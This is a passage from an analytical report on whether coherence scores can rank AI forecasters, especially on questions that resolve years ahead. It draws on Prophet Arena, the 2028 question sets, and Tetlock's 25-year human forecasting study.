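A coherence score also can't separate good forecasters if the test is too easy. This happened in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025), which used Prophet Arena, a benchmark built on events from the prediction market Kalshi. The paper scored 21 models and model settings on two checks, with higher scores being better. The first required the probabilities of rival outcomes to add up to 100%, within a small tolerance. The second required that no outcome be more probable than one it implied.

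On sums, every model scored between 0.993 and 0.996. Even if the test covered all 1,367 events in the benchmark, the spread would be about four events, too few to rank the models. DeepSeek-R1 came first, although it had the worst Brier score of the 21 models, at 0.303. The others ranged from 0.184 to 0.234.

Scores on implied outcomes varied more, from 0.901 to 0.999, but their rank correlation with accuracy was only about 0.2, which could easily arise by chance with 21 models. Grok-3-Mini had the lowest consistency score but was among the six or so most accurate. Yang and colleagues concluded that most models already handle such logical relations reliably.

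Less than a year later, Andrews and Sarkar found that the worst of their models was nearly 100 times as incoherent as the best. Both findings can be right, because Prophet Arena made coherence much easier. Its prompt asked for the probabilities of all of an event's outcomes in one answer, so the model could make them add up as it wrote them. The prompt also included current market prices, which tend to be roughly coherent, and most models stayed close to them. Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock-return event in a separate query, and their models had no such prices to copy. When GPT-OSS-120B saw all 14 events together, its contradictions nearly vanished.

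Prophet Arena's scoring was also more lenient. It counted passes and failures, while Andrews and Sarkar measured the size of the worst contradiction. In the earlier stock example, the forecaster gave 40% and about 38% to two narrow ranges but about 82% to the wide range that combines them. A bettor can profit from these answers, but they would pass Prophet Arena's rule for implied outcomes because the forecaster gave the wide range a higher probability than either narrow one.

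The ceiling therefore depends on the test as much as on the models. If every candidate passes nearly every check, the remaining differences are mostly noise, and picking the top scorer is almost a random choice. Testers can respond by asking for each probability separately, measuring how large the contradictions are, and adding events with more relationships between them. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the only model tested on joint events across two stocks, was much less coherent on them, so the test can still be made harder for good models. A harder test would probably separate close rivals more clearly, but nobody has yet shown that it would also rank them correctly by accuracy.

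## Ranking forecasters on questions that resolve years from now

A buyer who needs forecasts about next month can test the candidates on questions that resolved last month, but no such test exists for forecasts about 2036. Ten-year questions that can be scored today date from 2016 or earlier, and every current model learned what happened after 2016 from its training data. FutureSearch concludes that the only way to measure a leading model's accuracy over a decade is to wait for the decade to pass. A model trained only on text from before 2016 could be tested now, but we would learn little from it about the models people want to use.

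There is also little evidence on how accurate people's long-range forecasts are. In 2019, the funder Open Philanthropy reviewed past long-range forecasts and found that many were too vague to grade.

Researchers can calculate coherence scores without knowing outcomes, so they can score forecasts for any year. FutureSearch argues that nothing in its measure favours 30-day questions over 30-year ones. This is true of the calculation, but the measure relies on a reviewing model's judgement of which forecasts are implausible together, and FutureSearch has tested that judgement only on questions that resolve within weeks or months. The firm would not trust any single number for forecasts decades ahead, though it considers consistency the best signal available. Nobody seems to have compared a coherence ranking of AI forecasters with their accuracy several years later.

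### Scores for 2028 and beyond

Paleka and colleagues built the 2028 questions for this purpose. GPT-4o wrote them as if on 1 October 2024, with a target date of 1 January 2028. An example is whether Switzerland will hold a referendum on joining the European Union by then. The researchers used 900 such questions to make 300 groups for each of their ten checks.

They scored only one forecaster on these groups, GPT-4o with written reasoning. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (Chandak et al., 2025) later added two more, the small model Qwen3-8B and OpenForecaster-8B, which is Qwen3-8B after training on about 50,000 resolved questions. Lower scores are better.

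| Forecaster | All ten checks, arbitrage | All ten checks, frequentist | Negation, arbitrage | Conditional, arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenForecaster-8B | 0.026 | 0.165 | 0.063 | 0.033 |
| GPT-4o | 0.029 | 0.172 | 0.033 | 0.042 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.031 | 0.172 | 0.043 | 0.039 |

Training lowered the combined arbitrage score by 15%. The paper's main text gives 44%, which does not match its own table. The three forecasters have similar scores, and their ranking depends on which check is used. OpenForecaster-8B ranks last on the negation check, while GPT-4o ranks last on the conditional check, which tracked accuracy best in 2024.

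No outcomes have been published for these questions, and grading them early would be misleading. Most of them, like the question about civil war in Sudan, can resolve early only as yes, so yes answers will be overrepresented among those resolved so far.

Andrews and Sarkar also asked their stock-return questions about the first trading day after the second, fifth and tenth anniversaries of each date in their sample. The average arbitrage profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, compared with 0.0021 for the next day. Incoherence roughly quadrupled between one day and two years but did not grow after that, since the confidence intervals for the three later figures overlap almost completely.

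Distance in time may not be the cause. The long-range prompt also told the model to assume that the stock would still be listed and not to confuse one day's return with the total return over the years, and small changes to the prompt had already changed coherence a lot. The questions also don't require a view of the distant future. Nobody can know how a share will move on one particular day in 2035, so a sensible forecaster would answer with the usual frequencies of one-day moves. Andrews and Sarkar measured only one model, so their results can't rank forecasters, and the two-year questions will not resolve until the second half of 2027.

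### Whether short-range skill carries over

The evidence that coherence scores track accuracy covers only forecasts over days, weeks and months. Using these scores to rank forecasters on questions that resolve in 2030 assumes that the abilities behind good short-range forecasts still matter at long range, that the distant outcomes are at least partly predictable, and that nobody has trained or modified the forecasters to score well.

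Evidence against the first assumption already appears at 60 days. FutureSearch tested Claude Opus 4.8 in its own agent software and in Anthropic's, and the two versions tied on questions forecast 30 days ahead. At 60 days the version in Anthropic's software had a Brier score of 0.154, while FutureSearch's version stayed between 0.143 and 0.145 at both horizons. Chance alone would produce a gap like that about 3% of the time, so the result is only suggestive, though GPT-5.5 seemed to show the same weakness in OpenAI's software. Both versions used the same model, so no benchmark of the model alone could have detected the difference. FutureSearch could check whether coherence detects it by calculating its revision score separately for the 30-day and 60-day questions.

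The top-ranked model can also change at a longer horizon. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) compared two models trained to forecast stock prices with the general-purpose model GLM-5.3, using a score where higher is better.

| Model | Short horizons | Long horizons |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model, 30 billion parameters | 56.4 | 52.3 |
| Trained model, 8 billion parameters | 49.3 | 43.7 |
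| GLM-5.3 | 48.9 | 57.4 |

GLM-5.3 went from last to first. Someone who had picked a long-range forecaster by its short-range score would have picked the wrong one.

Merrill and colleagues, who had seen stronger models forecast worse at long range in the strategy game, found the same pattern in historical data that they had not selected for crashes. They gave models the first 12 weeks of case counts from 1,339 pre-vaccine measles seasons in American states and asked for forecasts up to 20 weeks ahead. More capable models did better at two weeks (rank correlation 0.64), no better by eight weeks, and worse at 16 and 20 weeks (about −0.4). A coherence ranking that mostly followed capability would again tend to place the worse long-range forecasters higher.

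The reversal appeared only when the researchers scored the whole range of values that a model forecast as possible. It disappeared when they used the Brier score on yes-or-no questions about a single threshold. In the strategy game at its longest horizon, the correlation between capability and accuracy was −0.42 with the first method and 0.45 with the second. The choice of scoring method can therefore change whether more capable models rank as more or less accurate at long range.

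### Twenty-five years of human forecasts

The best evidence on whether long-range forecasting skill exists comes from human forecasters. In *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) graded forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and another 34 made in 1997. The forecasters gave the probability that particular countries would openly become nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group did the same for 40 possible border changes and secessions. Most had about a minute per country.

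The table gives Brier scores. The base-rate column is for a hypothetical forecaster that knew in advance how often such events would happen and always forecast that frequency.

| Topic and horizon | Share that happened | Base rate | Non-experts | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 2% | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 12% | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
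| Borders, 5 years | 10% | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 13% | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 23% | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

Some forecasting skill lasted for 25 years. Experts on nuclear weapons gave an average probability of 72% to the countries that acquired them within that time and 9% to those that did not. On borders, expertise made no difference at any horizon, and errors grew two and a half times as fast as they did on nuclear weapons. This gives the extrapolation some support, since on each topic the comparison between experts and non-experts was similar at 10 and 25 years. But Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose slow-changing subjects to give forecasters a reasonable chance, and forecasters would have done much worse on questions such as who will be president in 25 years.

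They also tested whether forecasters treated accumulating risk logically. If an event has a constant probability f in each five-year period, its probability over T periods is

P = 1 − (1 − f)^T

A forecaster who gives 20% for five years should then give 36% for ten and 67% for 25. On average, the 10- and 25-year forecasts differed from this formula's values by 8 points. Nuclear experts came closest to the formula and were also the more accurate group, and Tetlock and colleagues took this as a sign that coherence and accuracy go together.

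The evidence is weak because the link between expertise and a smaller gap was not statistically significant and the formula is not a law of probability. The laws of probability require only that a forecast never fall as the deadline moves later, a rule included in the forecasters' instructions. Risk can rise or fall over time, so forecasts of 20%, 25% and 28% for successively later deadlines are coherent.

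Following the formula can also make an initial error worse. Someone who wrongly gives 50% for the first five years would have to give 97% for 25 years, which produces a squared error of 0.94 if the event never happens. Someone who breaks the formula by giving only 60% for 25 years would have a squared error of 0.36.

Another result in the same study is more encouraging for coherence scores. Tetlock and colleagues combined the forecasts in two ways, with a simple average, which cancels noise, and with a method designed to pool different people's information. The pooling method did better at 5 and 10 years, but the simple average was slightly better at 25. They suggest that forecasters disagree that far ahead mainly because of noise. If the same is true of AI forecasters, contradictions should predict their relative accuracy better at long range than at short range, because contradictions are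 a sign of noise. In the stock-return study, where nobody could know much about the outcomes either, the correlation was very high.

But a long-range forecaster also needs to know roughly how often events happen, and most checks do not test this. Suppose one forecaster gives every disputed border a 20% chance of changing within 25 years and another gives every one 60%. Both can get perfect scores on the negation and paraphrase checks. Nine of the 40 border questions resolved yes, so the two forecasters' Brier scores would have been 0.175 and 0.315.

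The assumption that nobody has optimized for the score will become harder to defend over time, because the 2028 question groups are public. Paleka and colleagues point out that a model trained on these questions can't learn the answers, which don't exist yet. It could still learn to answer them consistently, so they suggest keeping part of any future set secret.

### A test that could settle it

Researchers could set up the missing comparison now:

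1. Choose about 30 forecasters and save their answers to the 2028 questions and all the related questions, asking each in a separate query.
2. Publish three rankings of the forecasters before the outcomes are known: by a coherence score chosen in advance, by a broad index of general capability, and by Brier score on recent short-range questions.
3. When the questions resolve, rank the forecasters by their Brier scores on them and see which of the three earlier rankings came closest.
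4. Calculate the partial correlation between the coherence score and the final Brier score, holding the other two measures fixed.

The main alternative to the coherence score is the short-range Brier score, which a developer can already obtain within hours by pastcasting. If the Brier score predicts long-range accuracy as well as the coherence score does, there is little reason to use coherence for this purpose. Forecasters that the two measures rank differently are the most useful for comparing them.

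Some of the 2028 questions need replacing first. One is whether Australia's economy will grow by at least 3% in three consecutive years before 2028, which one weak year since 2024 would in practice have already settled. The test should also include quantities, such as the size of an economy, because it would otherwise miss Merrill and colleagues' reversal.

Forecasts made now about the start of 2028 look only about a year ahead. For longer horizons, old forecasts may be more useful. *ForecastBench* describes a contest that originally asked for forecasts at eight horizons, from 7 days to ten years. Half of the questions for language models combined two simpler ones, and the models gave a probability for each of the four possible combinations, such as the first event happening without the second. To be coherent, the four probabilities must add up to 100% and agree with the forecasts for the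 separate events. If the models answered in separate queries, researchers could calculate coherence scores from the 2024 forecasts, compare them with the one-year outcomes today, and repeat the comparison when the three-year outcomes are known in 2027.

A simulated world offers a quicker but less realistic check. In the strategy game that Lee and colleagues used, questions about later turns were harder, as in real life, but researchers can get the answers by letting the game run. They could ask models related questions about the same distant turn and see whether the more coherent models were also more accurate.

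### Why 900 questions may count as 90

The 2028 test would be less precise than its number of questions suggests. If one forecaster expects a global recession in 2027 and another does not, whichever is right will gain on dozens of questions about growth, unemployment, elections and interest rates. Those questions amount to a few independent questions, or perhaps only one.

A standard formula gives the size of the effect. If the gap between two forecasters' squared errors has a correlation of r between any two questions, then n questions carry as much information as

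n / (1 + (n − 1) · r)

independent ones. With 900 questions and a correlation of only 0.01, the result is about 90. However many questions the researchers add, it can never exceed 100. By the estimate in *Foresight Arena*, 90 questions can reliably detect a difference of about 0.04 in Brier score, far more than separates the leading forecasters. The 3,000 groups don't help, because their answers follow from the outcomes of the 900 questions.

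Short-range tests have the same problem, but their questions can be spread over many months with different news. Asking about the same thing on several dates adds less evidence than asking the same number of separate questions. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) got 591 outcomes from 200 ForecastBench questions by grading them after 7, 30 and 90 days, but a share price that is up after 30 days will often still be up after 90.

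A long-range score can depend on only a few events. In Tetlock and colleagues' data, five of the 42 nuclear questions at 25 years had positive outcomes, all from India, Pakistan and North Korea. Three of the nine border changes involved Ethiopia.

A single event can reverse a ranking. On the risk of nuclear war, the experts' average Brier score was 0.01 and the non-experts' was 0.06, because the experts had given lower probabilities and no war occurred. If one had broken out before 2007, the experts would have scored worse, at 0.85 against the non-experts' 0.73.

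Rare events that don't happen barely affect the Brier score. Paleka, Goel and colleagues imagine a question set in which half the questions are coin tosses and half concern events with a 5% chance. Perfect foresight about the rare events would improve the overall score only from about 0.149 to 0.125. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for catastrophes, since it penalizes a forecaster much more heavily than the Brier score does for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

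Luck in the outcomes would also weaken any correlation in the 2028 test. If half of the variance in the forecasters' 2028 Brier scores came from luck, a true correlation of 0.8 between coherence and long-range skill would appear as about 0.57. Spreading the questions across several deadlines and a wider mix of subjects would reduce the effect of luck more than adding another thousand questions about the same year.
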